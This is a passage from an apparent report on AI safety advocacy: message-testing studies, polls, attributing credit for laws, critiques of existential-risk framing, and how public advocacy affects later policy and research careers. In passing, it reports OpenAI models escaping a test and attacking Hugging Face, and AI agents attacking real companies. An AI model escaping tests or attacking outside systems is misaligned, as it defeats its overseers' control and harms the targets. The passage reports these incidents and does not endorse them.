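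The evidence on live events is weaker. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk by Soares about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, out of about 180 present, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. The study had no comparison group, Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, and the audience had chosen to attend. Still, newcomers are probably easier to persuade than specialists. When AI experts read articles and excerpts on AI safety for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), their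 concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance.

None of these experiments tested long online videos, although funders have spent millions of dollars on them. Researchers could run a fairly simple test by paying a random half of a survey panel to watch an AI in Context film and the other half to watch something unrelated, then questioning everyone the next day and again two months later. To detect a five-percentage-point difference in, say, support for mandatory AI testing, they would need about 1,600 people in each half at the final survey.

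### Which message, and from whom?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think communicators mostly shouldn't mention extinction. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and extinction came last of six themes. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced.

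The method ranks messages against each other, so a message could come last and still persuade people. It also relies on people's guesses about what would persuade them. With only three messages per theme, one badly written sentence can ruin a whole theme's result, as happened with mental health. Although the jobs theme did best, people in the accompanying focus groups seldom saw losing a job as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain.

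Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which liberals and conservatives reacted to scripts about AI risk. In July 2026 the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, and both groups found catastrophe much more plausible.

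The researchers also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to versions at random, so the story may not account for the whole effect. Still, most participants had never heard of the attack, even though it had been in the news. An incident can't persuade people who don't know about it, and reporters and campaigners have the job of telling them.

The July groups also supported six policies, such as incident reporting and an emergency off-switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So advocates may not need to convince people that AI could kill everyone before asking for a law. A campaign to ban superintelligence is more likely to need that argument, since people would want a stronger reason for a ban than for a reporting rule.

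### Does belief make AI a political priority?

Voters who expect AI to cause human extinction seem hardly any more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue. The opinion outlet The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in the week to 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in 18 put AI in their top two. These percentages are so small that rounding could account for the whole difference.

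Issues other than AI dominated the November midterms. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. AI can still matter a lot locally. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) mentions a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community.

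Campaign groups usually publish a different kind of figure, the share of voters who support a policy. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off-switch for the most powerful systems. Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) found that 69% of 1,004 likely voters would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, while 9% disagreed. Respondents could agree with these policies without giving anything up. The second survey's headline result, 80% to 10%, also came from a choice between two bundles, one of which combined human control with privacy and protection for children, so someone who cared only about children would probably have picked it. Like CeSIA's poll in France, these surveys can reassure politicians, but they don't show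 that anyone would vote against a politician who opposed a safety bill.

People also do much less than they say they will. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% did. The pessimistic statement, which had raised demand for government action, made no clear difference to willingness to sign, while the optimistic and balanced statements reduced it by about three percentage points. These results are a problem for the strategy in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which is to mobilise people with messages about jobs.

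Public awareness that AI could cause human extinction has grown. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise this awareness, surveys roughly 300 Americans at a time. Without mentioning AI, it asks them to list three things that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. With samples this small, the true size of the latest ten-point rise could be anywhere from about three to 17 points, but the increase since 2022 is far too large to be chance.

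It's unclear how much of this rise in concern is due to campaigners. ChatGPT came out just before the first survey, and the observatory suspects that faster AI progress and the incidents of summer 2026 caused the latest rise. Since the first survey, hundreds of millions of people have also used AI products, and some have lost work to them. Not all of the concern is about catastrophe. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that over the past year Americans have become more worried about AI's effect on the environment, which few AI safety groups work on.

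All these causes operated nationwide during the campaigns, so a national trend can't separate their effects from those of the campaigns. A campaign with a budget of several million dollars could find out more by advertising in 20 randomly chosen cities and polling in both those cities and 20 others. A new model or a rogue agent would affect both sets of cities, so any difference between them would probably come from the advertising.

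Jain and colleagues at The Argument think a crisis is the most likely way for AI to become a leading issue for voters. They compare it with abortion, where polls did not show how much voters would punish Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. If they are right, campaigners may do more good by having bills and trusted spokespeople ready for a crisis than by trying to move AI up a few places in voters' rankings of issues now. Until a crisis comes, officials, companies and lobbyists will probably decide most AI policy with little pressure from voters.

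### Who gets the credit for a law?

Even when a group gets the law it wanted, it is hard to know how much the group contributed. California's SB-53 had three sponsors, the support of one leading AI company and a report from the governor's experts. If the bill would have failed had any one of these been missing, the people behind each could truthfully claim to have made the law possible, and a funder who added up the claims would count the same law several times. A lobbyist who raised a bill's chance of passing from 40% to 50% would have done valuable work, but nobody could see it in the result, because the bill either passes or fails.

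In process tracing, a researcher studies a single case by listing the possible explanations for a decision, working out what evidence each would have left, and looking for it. For example, an advocacy group may say it got a whistleblower clause into a bill. An email from the group containing the clause's unusual wording, sent a week before the wording appeared in the bill, would be strong evidence. A calendar entry for a meeting would be weak evidence, because the group would have had meetings whether or not it influenced the bill. If an official report had recommended the same clause a month before the group's first email, the group's claim would be doubtful.

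Much of the evidence is private, as it is for the edits to SB-53. People also tend to remember their own part best. A careful researcher might establish who wrote a clause and still not know whether legislators would have thought of something similar on their own.

Comparing states avoids some of these problems. Suppose a group lobbies in five states and three of them pass a safety law, compared with one of five similar states where it doesn't lobby. If the lobbying had no effect, luck would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. Groups also prefer states where a legislator is already keen, which would create a gap without any lobbying. And states copy each other, so a success in California could lead to more laws both in states where the group lobbies and in states where it doesn't.

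Unplanned changes can allow fairer comparisons. The Center for AI Policy stopped lobbying in 2025 mainly because it ran out of money, not because Congress had lost interest. A researcher could compare how many of the offices its staff met often later sponsored AI bills with how many similar offices did so among those the staff had not yet reached.

History gives some reason for optimism. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a specific policy change since 1945. But that figure doesn't include the groups that tried and failed, so a job applicant can't use it to estimate the odds of success.

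### Does talk of existential risk help AI companies?

Some critics think this work changes policy in the industry's favour. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI executives with the tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. It argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophe instead, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign and research group AlgorithmWatch, points to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the warning about extinction and praised American companies' voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

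The suspicion extends beyond specialists. In October 2026, Talking Points Memo editor Josh Marshall wrote in *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* that it was bizarre for an industry to describe its product as essential, inevitable and quite likely to exterminate everyone.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that warnings about extinction attract investors to AI and so lead governments to neglect present harms. It argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and that it also explains why more people began to worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did attract investors, governments would not necessarily neglect present harms.

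Kayser-Bril shows that the retreat on the AI Act followed the warnings, but not that the warnings caused it. Kayser-Bril also treats the March 2023 call for a pause as an executives' plan, although a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, organised it. If warnings of extinction reliably protected companies from regulation, the industry's allies would have had little reason to put more than $100 million into a super PAC that opposes regulation.

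A narrower version of the criticism is stronger. An executive who warns of catastrophe can use the attention to ask for voluntary commitments, or for rules that suit a large company better than its smaller rivals. Advocates who rely on executives as expert witnesses help them do this, and the focus groups suggest that the advocates gain little among conservatives in return.

Institutions may also be easier to distract than individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, notes that the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. A person can worry about both bias and extinction, but a committee with time for four hearings on AI has to choose which harms to cover. Researchers could test this by counting hearings, bills and regulators' staff for each kind of harm before and after the warnings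 of 2023. Advocates for the two causes have sometimes helped each other, as when child safety and AI safety groups joined to defeat the moratorium on state AI laws.

### What employers and funders measure

Because they can't observe their effect on a law directly, organisations count things that are easier to see.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Views or viewer minutes | How many people watched, and for how long | Whether they believed it, remembered it or did anything |
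| Press mentions | That reporters find the group useful | Whether the story would have run anyway |
| People who say a message made them more concerned | That they understood what it was for | Whether their views really changed, or for how long |
| Support for a policy in a poll | That the policy is not unpopular | How much voters care about it |
| Petition pledges | Goodwill | How few people go on to sign |
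| Meetings with officials | Access | Whether an official changed position |
| Amendments and laws | A real decision | What would have happened without the group |

Asking people whether their views have changed is especially likely to overstate the effect. In a pilot for *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after an average of three minutes with educational material. People who have just read a warning can tell what answer the organiser hopes for. It would be better to ask a random half of participants how concerned they are before they read anything, ask the other half afterwards, and compare the two groups.

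The measures used to judge advocacy work also affect what staff do. A press officer whose contract depends on mentions has a reason to seek easy quotations, and a lobbyist with a target for meetings may spend an afternoon with four friendly aides instead of one hostile one. Counting only laws passed would also be unfair, because a governor can veto a bill that a good team worked on, and a weak team can get credit for joining a coalition that was going to win anyway.

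A funder could get better evidence at modest cost by hiring an independent interviewer to ask legislative staff, in confidence, which groups changed their minds and on what. Before each campaign, the advocates could also write down how likely they think the bill is to pass with their help and without it. Nobody can check the estimate without their help for a single bill, but after 20 or 30 bills their employer would at least know whether the estimates with their help were too optimistic.

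## How public advocacy affects later policy and research careers

Reputational spillover is the effect of a person's or group's public advocacy on how others later judge them or people linked to them. It can help or harm them, and a later employer can find out about past advocacy in a few minutes. Nobody has published figures on how often AI safety advocates lose or miss out on jobs because of it, so the evidence comes from individual cases, hiring rules, and experiments that mostly measure something else.

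### Searches of a candidate's posts

In the US Congress, a chief of staff or legislative director usually chooses new staff, sometimes with the member's approval. These staffers can see anything published under an applicant's name, including old posts, podcast appearances, signatures on open letters and photographs from protests. 80,000 Hours warns applicants for jobs in government or Congress to expect scrutiny of their social media.

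The employment law that covers Congress lets congressional offices consider party membership and political compatibility when hiring. Federal agencies may not choose career civil servants by party, though security clearance investigators can look at public posts. Public advocacy therefore carries the most risk for people seeking jobs on a politician's own staff or as political appointees.

An applicant's tone may matter more than their view of AI. An aide speaks for the member, so the chief of staff will wonder whether a reporter or an opponent could use an old post to embarrass the office. A post arguing for mandatory testing is unlikely to cause that problem, but one calling the member's party stupid might. Deleting the offending post only partly helps, because other people may have kept copies.

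Public writing can also get someone hired. Experts told 80,000 Hours that a thoughtful presence on X or a newsletter shows skill, and that legislative staff and AI company employees spend a lot of time reading both. 80,000 Hours recommends a professional tone and detailed knowledge of current events for legislative work, and reaching as many people as possible for grassroots work. One account can't easily do both. A post that reaches a million people by calling a company reckless would impress a campaign group, but might worry a committee that has to question that company's executives fairly.

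### Partisan labelling

Politicians and their appointees can place an applicant in a political camp without meeting them, by looking at the applicant's past employers, who funds those employers, and which politicians praise them. This matters most for political appointments and for committee staff, whose jobs can disappear when the majority changes.

In November 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of manufacturing public distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the US, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He blamed the difference on "propaganda money" from donors linked to effective altruism. (An earlier section deals with the sums involved.)

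Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work and that AI has enormous potential as well as risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, said the hundreds of organisations on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map share some language but don't necessarily coordinate. He also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs rather than the extinction scenarios these donors emphasise.

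Adelstein's second argument is a good answer to Sacks. If donors had created the distrust, the subject they care about most should rank near the top of the public's concerns, and it doesn't. The poll also gives Sacks's claim little support, since China and the US differ in media, economies and governments as well as in how much AI safety groups spend.

Sacks attacked donors, not their grantees' employees, but an official who accepts his account could check an applicant's CV against the map. That official would then see little difference between someone who spent two years studying chip security at a funded think tank and someone who organised protests.

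Other officials have used similar language. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, invoked effective altruism in an attack on Anthropic. By September, President Trump had largely dismissed worries about AI as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). Voters don't clearly favour either party on AI. In a Washington Post poll cited by 80,000 Hours, 51% trusted neither party on the issue, 19% trusted the Democrats and 18% the Republicans. So an advocate can still work with both parties, but a job that depends on the White House carries more risk than one with a senator who has sponsored a bipartisan AI bill.

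### Association with a funder or movement

People can suffer for their associations even if they have said nothing in public. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards focusing on speculative dangers and adopting rules that would benefit leading AI companies with ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon denied promoting any particular policy.

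The funding and placements were real, but it was much harder to show that fellows had steered an office towards a donor's opinions. The same difficulty arose two years later, when OpenAI complained about a Tarbell fellow's article for NBC. Horizon kept placing fellows after the article appeared, so some offices evidently weren't put off. Outsiders don't know whether other offices turned fellows away, or whether any fellow later missed out on a permanent job.

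The host office decides in these cases, and it can see the fellowship on the applicant's CV and the grant on the funder's website. Fellows are more exposed than ordinary staff because an outside organisation pays them while they work on public business.

Paul Christiano's appointment shows that a strong candidate can get a government post despite public warnings about AI and links to effective altruism. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, had said in 2023 that AI might well take over and kill most people. In March 2024, VentureBeat quoted anonymous sources who said that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology were threatening to resign over his expected appointment to the US AI Safety Institute, because of his links to effective altruism. The government appointed him the next month. The Trump administration later renamed the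 institute, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes him as head of safety at the renamed institute, although he is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. However, few applicants have his research record, and a junior candidate would be easier to drop.

Some people respond by disowning effective altruism. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as a key figure in the movement's early days who now denies any link. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, told Wired that she didn't identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy. A person may sincerely reject a label while keeping the friends and colleagues who came with it, but denials like these also give critics a reason to question that person's candour.

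The same ties are an advantage inside the movement. The evaluation group METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knows is "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. A year of visible campaigning can therefore make it easier to get a job at a safety nonprofit but harder to get some government jobs.

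### Peers' judgement of scientific neutrality

Research careers depend on the judgment of university hiring committees, journal reviewers and grant panels, who can see where someone publishes as well as what they post online. Public advocacy is riskiest for researchers without permanent jobs and for evaluators, whose results are useful only if companies and governments believe the evaluators are impartial.

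David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed AI alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger has also written that claims on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers, lead some established academics to think its users are very confident and know very little.

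Much of this suspicion is about method. Safety researchers often publish on their own forums without formal peer review. Language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing techniques because they don't read the academic literature. Someone who publishes in ordinary journals and conferences can answer these criticisms without giving up public advocacy.

A person who has told a television audience that AI will probably kill everyone, and then publishes a study that finds scheming, will be suspected of bias even if the study is sound. *Lessons from a Chimp* argues that researchers who already fear AI may read too much into signs of rogue behaviour, and that a small, close-knit group writes most of the papers reporting it. Publishing the planned analysis in advance and working with a sceptical co-author would help allay the suspicion.

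Academic opinion seems to be changing. Saphra calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, grew about twentyfold in three years. But applications show what students want to study, and hiring committees may take longer to change their minds.

### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

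Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), carried by MPR News. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that concern is greater among more senior employees.

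According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated". If Coxon's account of his shares is right, it counts against the idea that he was helping Anthropic to enrich himself. He may still have discussed the post with other people first, but that would be normal before such a step and wouldn't make the warning false. Someone who believes the warning will see his colleagues' support as independent confirmation from people with something to lose, while Sacks could see it as more coordination.

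The attention has focused on Coxon personally. Within about ten days, a Hindustan Times headline, *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026), called him the face of AI safety. It is too early to know how this will affect his career. A campaign group would presumably be glad to have him. An AI company might worry about what he would say if he left, and an office close to the White House might not want to defend hiring him.

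Hubinger and Marks took a different risk by speaking while still employed. Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity, but Nolan named his job and employer in the article, as almost any reporter would. Such a disclaimer makes clear that the company did not approve the statement, but it does little to separate the person from the company in later search results.

### Experiments on scientists who advocate

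*Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (John Kotcher and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the public trusts scientists less when they take a position. Each of the 1,235 American participants read one of six statements by an invented climate scientist and then rated the scientist's credibility. The statements ranged from a plain report of a finding to support for a specific policy.

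The scientist's credibility was equally high for five of the six statements, including one that supported limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when the scientist called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ between the statements. But about 200 people read each statement, so the experiment would probably have missed any loss smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The nuclear result suggests that credibility depends on which policy a scientist supports, perhaps because building more nuclear power stations is unpopular or because people don't expect a climate scientist to support it.

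Expressing partisan views does more damage to a researcher's credibility. In *Politicized Scientists*, Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg (2024) examined Twitter posts by 98,000 scientists between 2016 and 2022 and found a good deal of political expression. They also asked about 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists to rate invented academics whose posts ranged from politically neutral to strongly partisan. Respondents found the neutral academics most credible, and their trust in the academics and their research fell as the posts became more partisan, especially among respondents who supported the other side.

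In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Floyd Zhang (2023) reports an experiment with 4,260 people, some of whom were told that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted Nature much less, asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines, and had less trust in scientists in general. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose.

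| Study | Who took part | What the researchers varied | Effect on the speaker | Effect on other scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues | 1,235 Americans | A scientist's statement about climate | Loss only for the nuclear power policy | None detected |
| Alabrese and colleagues | About 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists | Party politics in an academic's posts | Bigger loss for stronger posts | The published summary gives none |
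| Zhang | 4,260 Americans | News of a journal's endorsement | Large loss among the candidate's opponents | Loss among the same people |

Together, the studies suggest that an AI researcher can support a testing law without losing much public trust, but can lose more by endorsing a candidate. This difference matters because donors who want AI regulated are now paying for election campaigns.

All three studies measured public trust, but employers consider other things when they hire. A chief of staff may find an applicant credible and still reject them as a political liability, or may prefer a partisan applicant because the legislator they work for is partisan. The 135 journalists come closest to gatekeepers because they choose whom to quote, but they weren't hiring anyone.

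An older experiment did measure hiring. For *Does Politics Influence Hiring?* (2015), Karen Gift and Thomas Gift sent 1,200 invented CVs in response to job advertisements in one very conservative US county and one very liberal one. Applicants with ties to the locally unpopular party heard back less often than those with no party ties, while ties to the popular party brought no clear benefit. These were ordinary jobs, and party membership isn't the same as campaigning on AI, but the pattern matches Zhang's. Researchers could repeat the test by sending think tanks pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the applicant spent a year at a protest group or a research institute.

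### When public work led to a post

In several well-known cases, people spoke publicly about AI risk and then got influential jobs. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the Financial Times in April 2023 calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". Two months later the British government chose him to lead its new AI taskforce, which became AISI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in March 2023. That November the British government chose him to chair an international scientific report on AI safety.

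Dean Ball started the newsletter *Hyperdimensional* in 2024, argued in it against California's SB-1047, and joined the White House as an adviser on AI policy the following year. His writing let officials see how he thought, and it helped that they broadly agreed with him. If he had spent that year campaigning for the bill, the newsletter would probably have ruled him out for the job.

The researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Anthropic hired him later that month. Publicly criticizing a company can make a researcher more attractive to its rivals, particularly if they claim to do better on the issue being criticized.

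These cases overstate the average advocate's chances, because people whom a government or laboratory quietly turned down don't appear in the news. Hogarth, Bengio and Leike were also established before they spoke, so their warnings drew employers' attention to their existing expertise. An employer who looks up a 23-year-old with no publications may find only that they took part in a protest. Ball's route, writing two pages of careful analysis every week for a year, is the easiest to copy.

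### What one person's advocacy costs other people

Public advocacy also affects people who had no say in it. Sacks accused university laboratories, charities and bloggers of being part of the same conspiracy. Judging by Kotcher's and Zhang's experiments, arguing for a policy is less likely to hurt colleagues than endorsing a party.

Failed predictions could do more lasting harm. In 2023, after many leading scientists and executives had warned of extinction from AI, some people who shared their concern worried that the warning had succeeded too early. News reports gave the impression that catastrophe was only a few years away, but dangerous AI might take decades to arrive. In that case, they argued, people in 2028 would have seen AI's benefits and everyday harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. Politicians who had staked their reputations on it would be embarrassed,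 and people would stop listening even though the danger might be increasing.

Critics of this argument replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody would call the early warnings foolish. Its defenders answered that useful, apparently harmless products could still make people complacent.

So far the critics look closer to the truth. AI agents have attacked real companies, and the share of Americans who name AI as a possible cause of extinction has more than doubled since April 2024. But that could change, because some warnings now give dates. Coxon wrote that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. If no disaster has happened by 2031, opponents will quote that sentence to legislators who have never heard of him.

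How much a decade without a catastrophe should count against a forecaster depends on the probability they gave. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10% and another at 1%. If none happens, the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the evidence favours the second by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99 ÷ 0.90). If the first had said 90%, the factor would be about 10 (0.99 ÷ 0.10), and people would be right to trust them much less. By this reasoning, a decade without a catastrophe would count only slightly against Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent", provided the estimate behind it isn't far above 10%.

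A headline such as "researcher says AI could kill everyone within ten years" leaves out the researcher's estimate of a 90% chance that it won't. People tend to remember the headline, so they may conclude that the researcher was wrong if the ten years pass safely. Advocates can protect their colleagues' credibility by putting the chance of being wrong in the same sentence as the warning, and by explaining why a rule would be worth having even if the danger is 20 years away. Cooperating with people who work on bias and other present harms would also help, since their warnings will come true sooner if the catastrophe is late.

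### One applicant, two different years

Suppose a 24-year-old politics graduate wants to become a legislative assistant covering technology for a member of Congress. She could first spend a year at a group that protests against AI companies, or a year in a state legislator's office. The table shows what a chief of staff might see in each case.

| | Year at a protest group | Year in a state legislator's office |
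|---|---|---|
| Main work | Trained 40 volunteers and arranged six meetings with politicians' local offices | Followed 60 bills, wrote memos and answered voters' letters |
| Referee | The group's director | A legislator |
| First search result | A photograph of her with a banner outside an AI company | A staff page |
| Likely worry | Would she work hard on a compromise she thinks too weak? | Does she know enough about AI? |

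The second worry is easier to deal with, because she can study AI in the evenings and bring a sample memo to the interview. The first worry is about her loyalties, and she can't settle that in a single interview.

Suppose she applies to 30 offices. Ten of the members are keen to regulate AI, ten have no strong view and ten are hostile. After the year in the state office, she has a 10% chance of an interview at each, so she can expect three interviews. After the protest year, she still has a 10% chance with the keen members, who like her commitment, but only 4% with those who have no strong view and none with the hostile ones, so she can expect 1.4 interviews (1.0 + 0.4 + 0).

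The percentages are invented, but they help distinguish two causes that are easy to confuse. Hostile offices account for 1.0 of the 1.6 lost interviews, and that loss is due to her reputation. Undecided offices account for the other 0.6. At least part of that loss is due to her inexperience, since these offices want someone who has followed a bill through a legislature, and she would have lost interviews for that reason after a year at a bank too.

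She could undo some of the harm the protest year did to her job prospects. One of the six local offices might give her a reference, and she could truthfully describe the work as training volunteers and preparing meetings, which would be useful to a member who needs constituents to turn up. She could also apply mainly to the keen members, though they may lose their seats.

Doing both jobs, starting with the state office, would be better. She would keep the experience and the legislator's reference when she protests afterwards, although the photograph will still appear in a later search. But the protest group may need organisers this year, and she may care more about the campaign than about working in Congress.

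### Limiting the risk

The most common advice is to speak in public only about AI and to decline questions on other political subjects. The experiments support this, and the scientists whom Alabrese and colleagues surveyed largely agreed that academics should limit political posts outside their expertise. Researchers lose little candour by declining, since few people need an alignment researcher's opinion on immigration. But some disputes involve both AI and politics. Someone who works on military AI can hardly avoid the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and people often guess a speaker's politics anyway. In such cases it is safer to explain what each side wants and where the technical evidence is relevant than to pretend to have no view.

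Working without a byline leaves little for a hostile official to find, but it is also less candid, because the public never hears the argument. People who want to be heard could publish technical explanations under their own names and let their organisation make the demands.

Some people take a government job first and wait to say anything controversial. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that too much caution can mean downplaying how serious a problem is or missing the chance to act on it. How much people lose by waiting depends on when they expect dangerous systems. Someone who expects them in 2045 loses little by spending three quiet years in an agency, but a person who agrees with Coxon about the end of the decade would be silent for most of the time that matters, and doubts they will have the career they are protecting.

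Candidates shouldn't hide a campaigning past, since an employer who discovers it later will object to the concealment as well as the campaigning. They can raise it themselves, say what they would do differently, and describe a time they carried out a decision they disagreed with. A referee who opposed their campaign but found them honest would be more persuasive than anything they could say themselves.
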